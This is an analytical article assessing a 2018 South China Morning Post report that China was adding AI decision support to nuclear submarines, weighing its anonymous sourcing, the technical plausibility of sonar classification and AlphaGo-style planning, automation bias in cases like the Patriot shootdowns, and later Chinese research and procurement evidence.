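# The 2018 South China Morning Post report on AI decision support for Chinese nuclear submarine commanders

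## What the report said and who its sources were

The South China Morning Post's *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills* is a news story by Stephen Chen in Beijing. The analyst Elsa Kania dated it to 4 February 2018 in Defense One's *Chinese Sub Commanders May Get AI Help for Decision-Making* (2018). Its main claim is that Chinese researchers were updating the old computers on China's nuclear submarines with an AI system that would help commanding officers think and make decisions. One unnamed scientist vouched for the project's existence.

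The newspaper is an English-language daily based in Hong Kong. The Chinese technology company Alibaba owned it at the time, having agreed to buy it in December 2015, according to Fortune's *Alibaba To Buy the South China Morning Post* (2015). Marketing-Interactive's *Alibaba completes SCMP acquisition, tears down digital paywall* reports that Alibaba removed the website's paywall when it completed the purchase. People around the world could therefore read an account of a sensitive Chinese naval programme in English for free, and Kania took the choice of outlet as a sign that Beijing wanted people to notice it.

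### Submarines, sonar and decision support

"Nuclear submarine" can mean two different vessels. An attack submarine (SSN) hunts ships and other submarines, and is called nuclear because of its engine, which lets it stay under water for months. A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) has the same kind of engine but also carries long-range missiles with nuclear warheads, and its main task on patrol is to stay hidden.

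On either kind of submarine, the commanding officer decides where the boat goes, how deep and how fast, whether a faint noise is an enemy, and whether to close in, slip away or fire. The officer has little information for making these decisions. Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submariners depend on sound. For a crewed craft in the deep sea, sound is the only link to the ship above, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Does Manned Submersible Shenhai Yongshi Communicate with Its Mothership Robustly?* (2019).

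Sonar uses sound to find things under water. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which measures distance well but also reveals the sender's position to everyone nearby. Passive sonar only listens, for sounds such as the beat of a propeller or the hum of a pump. Navies use passive sonar constantly, in peace and war, to locate and track submarines, as CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* explains. Chen's short definition of sonar mentions only the emission of pulses, omitting the listening that occupies a submarine's sonar operators for most of a patrol.

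A decision-support system is software that gathers and interprets information and suggests options to a person, who makes the decision. The military argument for such systems is usually that there is too much data for people to handle unaided. For example, Pineiro's 2020 US Marine Corps thesis on AI decision support, *Gaining a Cognitive Advantage*, starts from the complaint that sensors and robotic systems already produce more data than people can exploit.

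In the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, a submarine's captain has not always had final authority on board. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command*, senior officers have traditionally sailed along as "mission commanders", an attempt to end the practice came only in 2018, and it was still uncertain afterwards how much autonomy captains had. Chen wrote of "commanding officers" without discussing this arrangement. Software meant to relieve the captain might in practice end up advising the mission commander.

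### The anonymous scientist

Nearly all the story's information about the project itself comes from someone Chen described as "a senior scientist involved with the programme". The scientist spoke on condition of anonymity because the project was sensitive. Chen did not give the scientist's employer, field or role in the work.

This scientist said China was adding AI to the computer systems on its nuclear submarines, systems that Chen called "rugged old". The scientist said a submarine has great destructive power but "its brain is actually quite small", and that a decision-support system with "its own thoughts" would reduce commanding officers' workload and mental burden and give the navy an upper hand in battle. The scientist also said Beijing took the programme very seriously and was putting abundant resources into it.

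The South China Morning Post was most specific about what the military wanted. The system had to follow and understand complicated undersea operations as they changed. It also had to be simple in structure, so that less could go wrong, as well as compact and compatible with the computers already on board. These requirements conflict, since software that can keep up with a battle tends to need a lot of computing power, and a submarine's hardened old processors have little to spare. The scientist compared the job to "putting an elephant into a shoebox". The military cared less about fancy features than about making sure "the thing does not screw up amid the heat of a battle".

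This sounds like an engineer talking about a difficult client, which counts in the scientist's favour, but only a little. Anyone who has worked on military electronics, in any country, could have produced the same list without knowing of a particular project.

The scientist also said that the military had no current plan to shrink submarine crews once the technology was ready. "There must be a human hand on every critical post," the scientist told Chen, for "safety redundancy", meaning that a person stands by in case the machine fails. The scientist did not list the critical posts or mention the release of weapons.

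Chen directly quoted only about seventy words from the scientist, covering the small "brain", the shoebox, the military's dislike of failure and the human hand. The article describes the programme's existence, purpose and generous funding almost entirely in Chen's paraphrase. If the interview took place in Chinese, as seems likely in Beijing, the quotations are translations, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the wording of a phrase like "its own thoughts".

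### What Chen wrote without a source

Some of the story's most striking statements are not attributed to any source. Chen wrote, for example, that a convolutional neural network underpins a system that can "develop new strategy without human intervention". Such a network is a machine-learning model that learns to recognise patterns in images, or in sound turned into images. The claim fits poorly with the scientist's account of a simple, compact tool whose main virtue is reliability.

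Chen then went through what an AI assistant "could" do for a commanding officer:

- work out how salinity and water temperature affect the accuracy of sonar
- recognise and flag threats faster and more accurately than human operators
- estimate the risks and benefits of a manoeuvre
- suggest moves that the captain had not considered

Chen wrote that the data for all this "could" come from the navy's growing observation networks, the boat's own sensors and daily dealings with the crew. Chen may have gotten the list from the scientist or from general reading about AI; readers can't tell which. Either way, "could" describes what software of this type might do, not a prototype, so retellings that change "could" to "will" overstate Chen's story.

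Other unsourced passages give plausible background that is not about the Chinese project. A nuclear submarine can take two decades to get from blueprint to launch, so its computers are often older than the hull, and the hardening that protects military electronics from shock and heat slows them down. A crew of 100 to 300 people confined together for months comes under stress, which may impair the officers' judgment. Chen argued that AI might now fit on small machines by pointing to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which within two years played much better on a tenth of the hardware.

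The subheading and photo captions attribute claims even more loosely than the article does. The subheading cites no source for the claim that China would gain "an upper hand in undersea battles". In the web version, the captions to the two photographs present the claims about updating the computers and easing the commanders' mental burden as fact, while Chen's text attributes both to the scientist. A reader who skimmed only the headline and captions would not have learned that the source was anonymous.

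### Zhu Min, Deng Zhidong and Joe Marino

Three people appear in the story under their own names. None of them confirms that the project exists.

Zhu Min, a professor at the Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closest. Chen called him a lead scientist in China's deep-water exploration programme. His team built the acoustic link between the research submersible *Shenhai Yongshi*, designed for dives to 4,500 metres, and its mother ship. The ship's own noise partly masked the signal, yet only about 6% of the data frames failed over 28 dives in 2017, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhu therefore knows a good deal about recovering weak signals from underwater noise, which is close to a sonar operator's problem, though the published work is on communication with research craft and not on warships.

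Zhu told the South China Morning Post that AI had been a fashionable word among China's submarine researchers for a couple of years. He said the technology had once been too far from application, but had progressed considerably, and there seemed to be "hope around the corner". He thought AI could "change the game under the sea" and that putting it on a nuclear submarine would be a natural next step. He also warned of a "runaway submarine", which Deng's comments contradict. Zhu's remarks are decent evidence that Chinese specialists were interested in the idea, but saying it would be a natural next step suggests that it hadn't happened yet, or that he didn't know whether it was happening.

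Deng Zhidong is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His university page, *Zhidong DENG*, lists work on artificial intelligence, computational neuroscience, self-driving cars and robots, with funded projects ranging from coal-mine rescue to autonomous driving in cities. It does not mention submarines. Deng told Chen that a driver can switch off the self-driving technology in some cars at any time, and that it "will be the same on a nuclear submarine". He was drawing an analogy from his own field, not speaking from inside knowledge of the submarine system's design.

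Chen seems not to have interviewed Joe Marino, co-founder and chief executive of Rite-Solutions, a Rhode Island engineering company that works for the US Navy. Instead, Chen quoted an article by Marino from the company's website and linked it to a 2017 survey on "disruptive technologies" by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon. Marino argued that American commanding officers could face an opponent able to make "faster, more informed and better decisions". This "cognitive advantage", added to the progress of rivals such as Russia and China in stealth, sensors and weapons, could threaten American dominance under the sea. He urged the US Navy to embrace AI and the defence industry to look into its use on submarines.

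Chen offered this quotation as a sign of a widening gap between the two countries in submarine AI, but it doesn't support that claim. Searches turn up no copy of Marino's article, so his argument is known only from Chen's excerpts. In the key sentence, the words about other countries' "advances in AI submarine technology" are in square brackets, which means Chen or an editor added them. In the words that are certainly his, Marino calls Russia and China competitors in stealth, sensors and weapons, but not in AI. He described a danger to be avoided and gave no information about a Chinese programme.

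He also had something to sell. Rite-Solutions has held a five-year, $20.3 million Navy contract for work on submarine combat control systems, according to Seapower's *Rite-Solutions Awarded Navy Combat Systems Engineering Services Contract*. In 2020–21 the company sponsored a student project, Rite-Solutions' *Applying Machine Learning Research for Undersea/Submerged Object Detection*, on one of the very uses of AI at issue here. Larger contracts followed: $88 million for submarine imaging and electromagnetic warfare, as reported in The Day's *Pawcatuck firm announces second major Navy contract in as many weeks* (2024), and then $243 million over five years for a programme called Combat Systems of the Future. (That is the figure in the text of Seapower's *Rite-Solutions Awarded $234M SBIR Phase III Contract for Combat Systems* (2025); the headline has two digits the other way round.)

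The Navy was already paying another firm for AI work under the Combat Systems of the Future name in January 2017, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ASSETT to apply artificial intelligence and machine autonomy to submarine combat systems* (2017). The contracts Rite-Solutions won years later show what a company like Marino's stood to gain if the Navy took his advice, though not why he gave it. He may have been right, but he was an advocate, and Chen told readers only that his company supported the "US Naval Undersea System Command". That name seems to be a mistake, because the customers in the company's contracts are the Naval Sea Systems Command and the Naval Undersea Warfare Center.

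The table sorts the main claims by who made them.

| Claim | Who made it | Support in the story |
|---|---|---|
| China is updating nuclear submarines' computers with AI | Anonymous scientist | Paraphrase; no second source |
| The system would ease officers' workload and mental burden | Anonymous scientist | Paraphrase, with three quoted words |
| It must follow complex operations and be simple, compact and compatible | Anonymous scientist | Paraphrase |
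| Fitting it in is very hard, and reliability matters most | Anonymous scientist | Direct quotation |
| No plan to cut crews; a person at every critical post | Anonymous scientist | Paraphrase and direct quotation |
| The system can develop strategy without human intervention | Chen | None |
| AI could flag threats, weigh manoeuvres and suggest moves | Chen | None; conditional wording |
| AI on a nuclear submarine is a natural next step | Zhu Min | Opinion of a named expert in underwater acoustics |
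| The crew could switch the AI off at any time | Deng Zhidong | Analogy with self-driving cars |
| An opponent with better AI would have a "cognitive advantage" | Joe Marino | Article on the website of a Navy contractor |

### What the story leaves out

Chen did not name the project or the institute, company or naval unit in charge of it. The story's only reference to funding is the phrase about abundant resources. It gives no schedule, and implies only that the technology was not yet ready for use. Chen did not specify the class of submarine, or even whether it was an SSN or an SSBN, so it is unclear whether the software would be used on a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The story contains no test results and cites no tender, patent, research paper, official statement or other document. It includes no comment from the Chinese navy or defence ministry, and does not say that either declined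 to give one.

Outsiders could have used any of these missing details to check the report. A project name can lead to procurement notices, an institute's name to its publications, and a submarine class to a shipyard. Without them, Chen's account fits a few researchers testing sonar software in a laboratory about as well as it fits a refit of the whole fleet. Secrecy would explain most of the gaps, but so would a project much smaller than the headline suggests.

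## Whether the technical and safety claims hold up

Outsiders can at least judge whether software could have done the jobs on Chen's list. The jobs range from some that were routine long before 2018 to some that would be ambitious now.

### Predicting where sound goes

Working out how salinity and temperature affect sonar is the easiest job, and it is mostly physics. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second. Its speed rises by three or four metres per second for each extra degree Celsius, a little over one for each extra gram of salt per kilogram of water, and a little under two for each extra 100 metres of depth. Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly, so a change of temperature with depth can hide a submarine or carry its noise a very long way.

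Navies had computer models of how sound travels through seawater decades before 2018. Their predictions are wrong mainly when the temperature and salinity readings are sparse or out of date, so the observation networks Chen mentioned would probably help more than a better algorithm. Neural networks can now improve these older models by speeding up the calculations, which is useful on a small computer.

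### Classifying a sonar contact

A contact is anything the crew has detected, whether or not they know what it is. Identifying its type is a natural job for a convolutional neural network. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, did it with recordings of civilian ships off Canada's west coast, in roughly these steps:

1. An underwater microphone records the sound, and software cuts the recording into five-second clips.
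2. The software divides each clip into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy at each pitch.
3. It lays the slices side by side to make a picture called a spectrogram, with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness as brightness. A pump running at a steady speed appears as a line, and a propeller's beat as regular stripes.
4. The network slides small filters across the picture. Early layers respond to simple shapes such as lines, and later layers to combinations of them.
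5. The last layer gives a score to each type of ship, and the highest score is the answer.

The network learns its filters during training rather than having them designed by hand. It predicts the type of ship in clips where the type is already known, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error.

Hashemi and colleagues used five equally common classes (cargo ship, passenger ship, tanker, tug and background noise), so random guessing would score 20%. A small convolutional network of a kind designed for phones scored 61.7% on ships absent from its training data, and the best network of any kind scored 66.5%. These are respectable scores for five-second recordings, but they do not support Chen's suggestion that AI could beat human operators. The test conditions were also easier than a submarine's. Each ship was within two kilometres of a fixed microphone,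 with no other vessel that close, whereas a submarine crew listens for much quieter targets from a moving boat with noisy machinery of its own.

Higher scores in this field may be inflated, because a network can do well by memorising a ship whose clips appear in both the training set and the test set. On one older dataset, keeping each ship's clips in only one of the two sets cut accuracy from 88.8% to 41.6%. A navy might accept some memorising, since it wants to recognise particular enemy submarines, but it should not expect the same accuracy on a submarine nobody has recorded.

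The main constraint is a shortage of recordings. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists seven public datasets, only one of which existed when Chen's story appeared. It contains 2.8 hours of sound, and when *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) used it, only 20 of the training clips were of pilot boats. The newest dataset has 4,521 hours, which was possible because civilian ships broadcast their identity by radio, so most of the recordings could be labelled with almost no effort.

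Submarines on patrol do not broadcast their identity. A navy has to record foreign submarines itself, work out from other intelligence which boat it was hearing, and keep the result secret, so it cannot easily pool data with anyone. The size of its rival's fleet limits how many different submarines it can record, and more hours of the same few boats would not help much. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of different ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of audio raised it by about one.

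Researchers have partly worked around the shortage. Cao and colleagues began by training a network on thousands of hours of unlabelled sound, and *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) adapts large speech models to ship noise. Simulation is less reliable, because detectors trained only on simulated sonar images often do badly on real ones, according to *SCTD 3.0* (2026). Kania wrote in Defense One in February 2018 that help with recognising underwater sounds was plausible in the near term and that more direct advice to commanders might follow as the technology matured, which still looks right.

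### Flagging threats

Knowing a vessel's type does not settle whether it is a threat. For example, the Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese navies all operate Russian-built Kilo-class submarines, so a Chinese captain who knew only that a submarine was Kilo-class would not know which navy it belonged to.

Hostile contacts are also rare, which is a problem for even an excellent classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that a navy's submarines detect 100,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile, and that the classifier catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

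| | Contacts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Not hostile | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. For half of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The classifier is still a useful filter, since a contact it flags has a one in 11 chance of being hostile, compared with one in 1,000 for contacts in general. But a tired operator who has just checked ten false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next one. A captain who treats every alarm as real will spend the patrol avoiding fishing boats, and the manoeuvres will make noise. A hostile contact that the classifier misses sets off no alarm, so the crew will find it only if somebody is still listening.

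Enemy targets have been even rarer for air defence crews. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, had nine enemy missiles to engage amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. Better classifiers since 2018 reduce errors, but they don't change how rare enemy targets are.

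### Choosing a move, and the AlphaGo comparison

To compare manoeuvres, a program has to predict the result of each one. Software in 2018 could calculate parts of this, such as how much noise the boat makes at a given speed. But passive sonar gives the direction of a sound and not its distance, which the crew has to estimate from how the direction changes over time. The program would therefore be ranking manoeuvres from an estimate of the opponent's position, without information about the opponent's orders, and such a ranking can easily look more certain than it is.

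Suggesting moves that the captain had not considered is harder still, and Chen conflated two technologies in describing it. Chen presented a convolutional network as the basis of a system that devises strategy, then cited AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero does contain a convolutional network, but a network that classifies spectrograms only identifies sounds and cannot devise strategy, however accurate it is.

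Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero learned its strategy through practice. For any position, its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search procedure then tries out about 1,600 continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays whole games against itself using this search, and training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the eventual winners. The improved network then guides the next round of games. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

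A program like AlphaZero depends on perfect knowledge of the rules. It knows which moves are legal, exactly what position each leads to and who has won at the end, and it sees the whole board. An undersea battle has no list of legal moves and no agreed final score, and most of the battlefield is invisible. In the *AlphaZero* paper, DeepMind's Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) limited their claim to games of perfect information and warned that AI systems often failed at even slightly modified tasks. Kania reported that PLA thinkers saw Go as roughly analogous to war and seemed to want an "AlphaGo for warfare".

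Hidden information turned out to be less of a barrier than it may have seemed. Programs were already beating professional poker players in 2017, and later ones reached expert level at the war games StarCraft II and Stratego. The large AI models of 2026 can also draft and compare plans from a written description of a situation, which no program of 2018 could do across a wide range of situations. Judging an unexpected move is now harder than proposing one, because the game-playing programs could practise in an exact copy of the game, while a navy would have to build a simulator and has almost no real battles to check it against. The only publicly known case of one submerged submarine sinking another was in February 1945.

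Chen's other remark about AlphaGo, that it came to need only a tenth of the hardware, is roughly right. The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 ran on 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, and AlphaGo Zero ran on four. The original version of October 2015 used 176 graphics processors, so the drop over the full two years was steeper, although the two types of chip are not directly comparable. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the reduction to better hardware as well as better algorithms.

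Those figures are for playing, and training takes far more computing power. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind trained AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, using 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games and another 64 to train the networks. AlphaZero needed only four to play. A navy could likewise train a network ashore and put only the finished version on the boat, which makes the anonymous scientist's shoebox more believable for a sonar classifier. This approach fits badly with Chen's description of a system that keeps acquiring knowledge and improving its skills, because learning at sea would take more computing power and a supply of correct answers, which a patrol rarely provides.

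### The runaway submarine and the off switch

Zhu Min and Deng Zhidong disagreed about what could go wrong. Zhu told the South China Morning Post that if the system started to have its own way of thinking, the result might be a "runaway submarine with enough nuclear arsenals to destroy a continent". Deng replied that there was no risk of machines rebelling, at least for the foreseeable future. He said an AI-powered machine "does not have a life" and that the crew could always switch it off, as with a self-driving car.

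Zhu's scenario requires software that can steer the submarine or fire its weapons, but Chen described software that only gives advice. The scenario also requires a ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), and Chen never specified that type. Zhu's underlying worry about letting a system learn without restraint is more reasonable. If the software changes during a patrol, the captain will be taking advice from a version that nobody has tested.

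Deng was probably right that an advisory program would not rebel, but whether it is alive matters little, because a lifeless machine can still do things its designers did not intend. An off switch helps when a failure is obvious, such as a frozen display, but not when the captain doesn't know the advice is wrong.

Self-driving cars are an awkward example for Deng's case because manual controls don't help drivers who have stopped paying attention. In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver died in the crash. The driver could have taken over, but had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role.

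### Automation bias and the human hand

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. The best-known military example involves the Patriot missile system.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so they could check targets again before firing, but this safeguard failed. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recounts that interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. The interceptor found no missile and hit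 a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned in 1992 about over-trust in automation. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also blamed weak links between units and the poor performance of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, so automation bias was only part of the cause. But requiring a person's approval did not reliably stop the errors. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and a human approved a target that the system had misidentified.

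A submarine crew should have an advantage over a missile battery crew because an encounter at sea often unfolds over hours, which leaves time to check the system's advice. Hawley also lists nuclear submarines among the organisations that stay wary and reliable in dangerous work, although Chinese crews may not fit that description. But after the shootdowns, an American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a submarine patrol closely resembles that.

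In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported a descending military one. Chen's argument that stress damages officers' judgment is therefore a fair reason to want such software, but a stressed crew can also misread good advice.

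Keeping a "human hand on every critical post", as the anonymous scientist describes, protects against a computer crash because someone who can do the job is already there. If those people actually work the controls, it also stops software from steering or firing by itself, which answers most of Zhu's worry. It protects much less against bad advice. Hawley complains that the US military's own requirement for human control has sometimes meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. People also lose skills when they mostly watch a machine work.

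A backup is useful only if it can be right when the main system is wrong. Five officers who read the same mistaken label are not checking it independently. A sonar operator can provide a second check by listening to the raw sound before seeing the software's answer, especially if the operator has practised on cases the software gets wrong. Chen wrote nothing about how the crew would use the system or train for it.

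## How far other evidence supports the report

Eight days after Chen's story appeared, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the fullest early assessment of it in Defense One. She took a scientist's willingness to discuss such a sensitive project with the South China Morning Post as a sign that Beijing wanted the story noticed. She thought the story might be a signal meant to deter China's rivals, "technological propaganda" that exaggerated the state of the research, or both. She also thought that outsiders could not verify the account and that any analysis based on it needed heavy caveats.

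She still found the project plausible because it fitted what she knew of the PLA. Chinese researchers had worked for years on machine learning for underwater sound. The PLA's Joint Staff Department had highlighted AI-assisted command in an authoritative article, and the PLA seemed to be developing similar aids for fighter pilots. This background makes it likely that somebody in China was studying decision aids for submarines in 2018. It is much weaker evidence for the particular project Chen described, since an exaggerated story would fit it equally well.

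Kania's inference about Beijing's wishes is weaker. It assumes that a Chinese scientist would not speak to a reporter without permission, but researchers everywhere talk up their projects to attract money or because they are proud of them. Chen could also have met the anonymous scientist through contacts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, since Zhu Min and the lead scientists in two of Chen's other submarine stories all worked at its institutes.

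Lin and Singer, in *A Chinese shipbuilder accidentally revealed its major navy plans*, describe how the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation briefly put plans for its next big naval projects online by mistake. The projects included a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, a new nuclear submarine and underwater robots, but Lin and Singer mention no decision aid for commanding officers.

Even if Kania was right about Beijing's wishes, the story would not be much more credible. According to Kirchberger (2023) in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, the Chinese government guards the technical secrets of its submarines but also advertises breakthroughs to look strong, and it routinely uses disinformation about advanced weapons. It might therefore publicise a project that is real, half-finished or imaginary, and publicity alone doesn't help a reader tell which.

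Official silence would not be informative either. Kirchberger notes that analysts sometimes discover a new type of Chinese submarine only after it is built, from satellite images or accidental footage, which would not show new software. She learns more from journal papers, job advertisements and the experiences of foreign customers. For a refit of nuclear submarines, the natural places to look would be the 719th Research Institute in Wuhan, which leads their design, and the Bohai shipyard in Huludao, which builds them.

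### Retellings of the story

Other outlets repeated Chen's story within days, but they relied on the same anonymous scientist, so a search for the story gives a misleading impression of wide agreement. In *China Building Artificial Intelligence-Powered Nuclear Submarine That Could Have 'Its Own Thoughts'*, published in Newsweek on 5 February, Zhao (2018) wrote that a senior scientist had "confirmed" that China was building nuclear submarines "that can think for themselves". "Confirmed" implies that the scientist was supporting someone else's claim, but the scientist was the only person making it. Zhao also wrote that the technology would eliminate human error, which Chen had not said.

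International Business Times' *China's nuclear submarines to be equipped with AI for undersea combat advantage* likewise opens by describing submarines that "would think on their own", but Chen had described software that advises an officer. The rewrite adds that the submarine "would be able to prevent" mistaken decisions, while Chen wrote about reducing the officers' burden.

Chen then repeated the claim in July 2018 in *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era*, citing only the newspaper's own February report. Chen wrote that the system "will help captains make faster, more accurate judgments", whereas the February report had mostly used "could". Chen also no longer specified nuclear submarines.

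According to a summary by CCAS, a think tank in New Delhi, a Chinese blog later cited foreign media on China's uncrewed submarines and said the navy was also developing AI for commanders of "ordinary submarines". The blog's details match Chen's July story so closely that Chen is probably the ultimate source. An analyst could easily mistake the blog, or the Indian summary of it, for independent Chinese confirmation.

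### Published research

Searches for independent evidence turn up Chinese research on several of the tasks Chen listed, but nothing about an AI system on a crewed nuclear submarine.

Some of the other evidence comes from the Institute of Acoustics, where Zhu Min works. Chen reported in *Chinese, US scientists develop AI technology to help detect submarines* that Niu Haiqiang, a scientist at the institute, led a team from Beijing and San Diego that used deep learning to locate sources of underwater sound. This could help a sonar crew work out how far away a target is. Sound reaches an underwater microphone by several routes, some of which bounce off the surface or the seabed, and how these arrivals combine depends on the source's distance and depth. A network trained on enough examples can infer the source's position from the resulting pattern.

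The researchers said their system should be able to track anything that makes a noise, from whales to nuclear submarines, using a simple listening device on a buoy, an underwater drone or a ship. A submarine commander would want the same ability. But the team presented the system as a way to find submarines and worked openly with American colleagues, so it is unlikely to have been part of the secret programme. Their work still supports Zhu's remark that the technology was getting closer to use.

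The PLA Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao, which trains submarine officers, has published work closer to Chen's subject. In *Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2024) consider how an uncrewed vehicle could decide on a torpedo attack by itself. They wrote that machine learning was relatively mature at recognising patterns but could not yet represent knowledge and reason logically well enough for engineers to use. They recommended combining it with combat simulation and older optimisation methods, and starting with narrow tasks such as choosing a position to attack from.

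Their paper first appeared in Chinese in 2023, five years after Chen wrote about a system that could develop strategy without human intervention. If the navy had such a system by 2023, these specialists at its submarine school either didn't know about it or couldn't disclose it.

An earlier paper from the academy shows what one of the narrow tasks involves. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven Autonomous Decision-making Method for the Effective Position of AUV Torpedo Attacks*, went about it as follows:

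1. They simulated torpedo attacks on surface ships in many different situations, and calculated how likely the homing torpedo was to detect its target in each.
2. They set a minimum acceptable probability, which turned the problem into a yes-or-no question about each firing position.
3. They trained several standard classifiers to answer the question, and found that methods combining many simple models did best.

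A trained classifier produces a result much faster than older calculation methods. Such models also need little computing power, so they would fit the anonymous scientist's "shoebox" far better than a system like AlphaGo. But they only classify a firing position as good enough or not, and someone still has to plan the attack.

The closest match to Chen's story is another paper from the academy. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi-supervised Learning Method for Intelligent Decision Making of Submarine Maneuvering Evasion*, trained a program to choose a submarine's evasive manoeuvres. This was difficult because a submarine gets only scattered information about its enemy, and experts who can label good and bad moves are scarce and expensive. The program first learns to condense this information into a more useful form, then learns from the results of its choices which manoeuvres work.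 It needs fewer expert labels than usual.

The training data came from reviews of commanders' tactical exercises over three years. Yang and colleagues prepared one version of the data that shows the whole situation and another limited to what one side could see, a sensible way to measure how much the hidden information matters. So the navy's own school has been using data from real commanders to work on one of Chen's more ambitious items, the choice of combat manoeuvres.

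Even so, the experiments used records of exercises, not a submarine at sea, and the paper's abstract refers only to "submarines", not specifically to nuclear ones. China has about 14 nuclear-powered submarines and more than 50 diesel-electric ones, according to the US Navy's intelligence director, Brookes (2026), in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*.

Sun, Jiao and colleagues (2020) proposed another decision aid, to help a submarine stay hidden on a voyage, in *Research on Stealth Assistant Decision System of Submarine Voyage Stage*. They published it in English, so the general idea of such software was evidently not secret. All these academy and decision-aid papers came out after February 2018, and academics often study problems that no one has hired them to solve. The papers therefore make Chen's story more believable as a description of where Chinese research was heading than as news of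 a programme already under way.

### Procurement and intelligence

Purchasing records are better evidence of what a military wants, because buying something requires money. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposals is a document inviting companies to bid. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select the documents from a larger collection. The model also translated them, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. They counted requests for data collection and for hardware that might run AI as AI-related, so the total is not a count of AI systems the PLA tried to buy.

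Probasco and colleagues found requests for decision support at every level, from forecasting world events to picking out targets. Many were for underwater tasks, such as recognising targets by their sound, improving the acoustic detection of submarines and helping torpedoes home in. Others were for determining the water's salinity and predicting how its temperature changes with depth. Recognising threats and predicting sonar conditions were both on Chen's list, so the PLA was certainly interested in these tasks by 2023. But Probasco and colleagues interpret the underwater requests mainly as an effort to counter American submarines, and they describe no request for software to advise the captain of a Chinese submarine.

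They also say that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The submarine force has this problem too. Some of the senior officers who sailed with captains to supervise them were spending 90 to 110 days a year at sea, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and one deputy flotilla commander asked how headquarters could possibly accompany every boat in wartime. Software that helped inexperienced captains make decisions would therefore appeal to the navy, though it may not trust them to use the software well.

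The CSET study could easily have missed a nuclear submarine project. It covers only public documents, which the PLA issued largely to attract companies that had not worked for it before. Most of the requests were for small projects, often due in three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. A navy is unlikely to buy the combat software for a nuclear submarine that way. The requests also came roughly five to seven years after Chen's story, and they don't show whether the PLA received what it asked for. Other researchers can't easily check the documents, because they are no longer online and the study does not cite them.

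American intelligence has not publicly corroborated the report. In March 2026, Brookes gave a congressional commission a detailed account of China's submarines, covering shipyards, missiles, noise reduction and the better sensors expected on the next generation of boats. He did not mention an AI aid for commanders. This counts only slightly against Chen's story, since an intelligence chief would have good reason not to reveal what he knew about the inside of a Chinese submarine.

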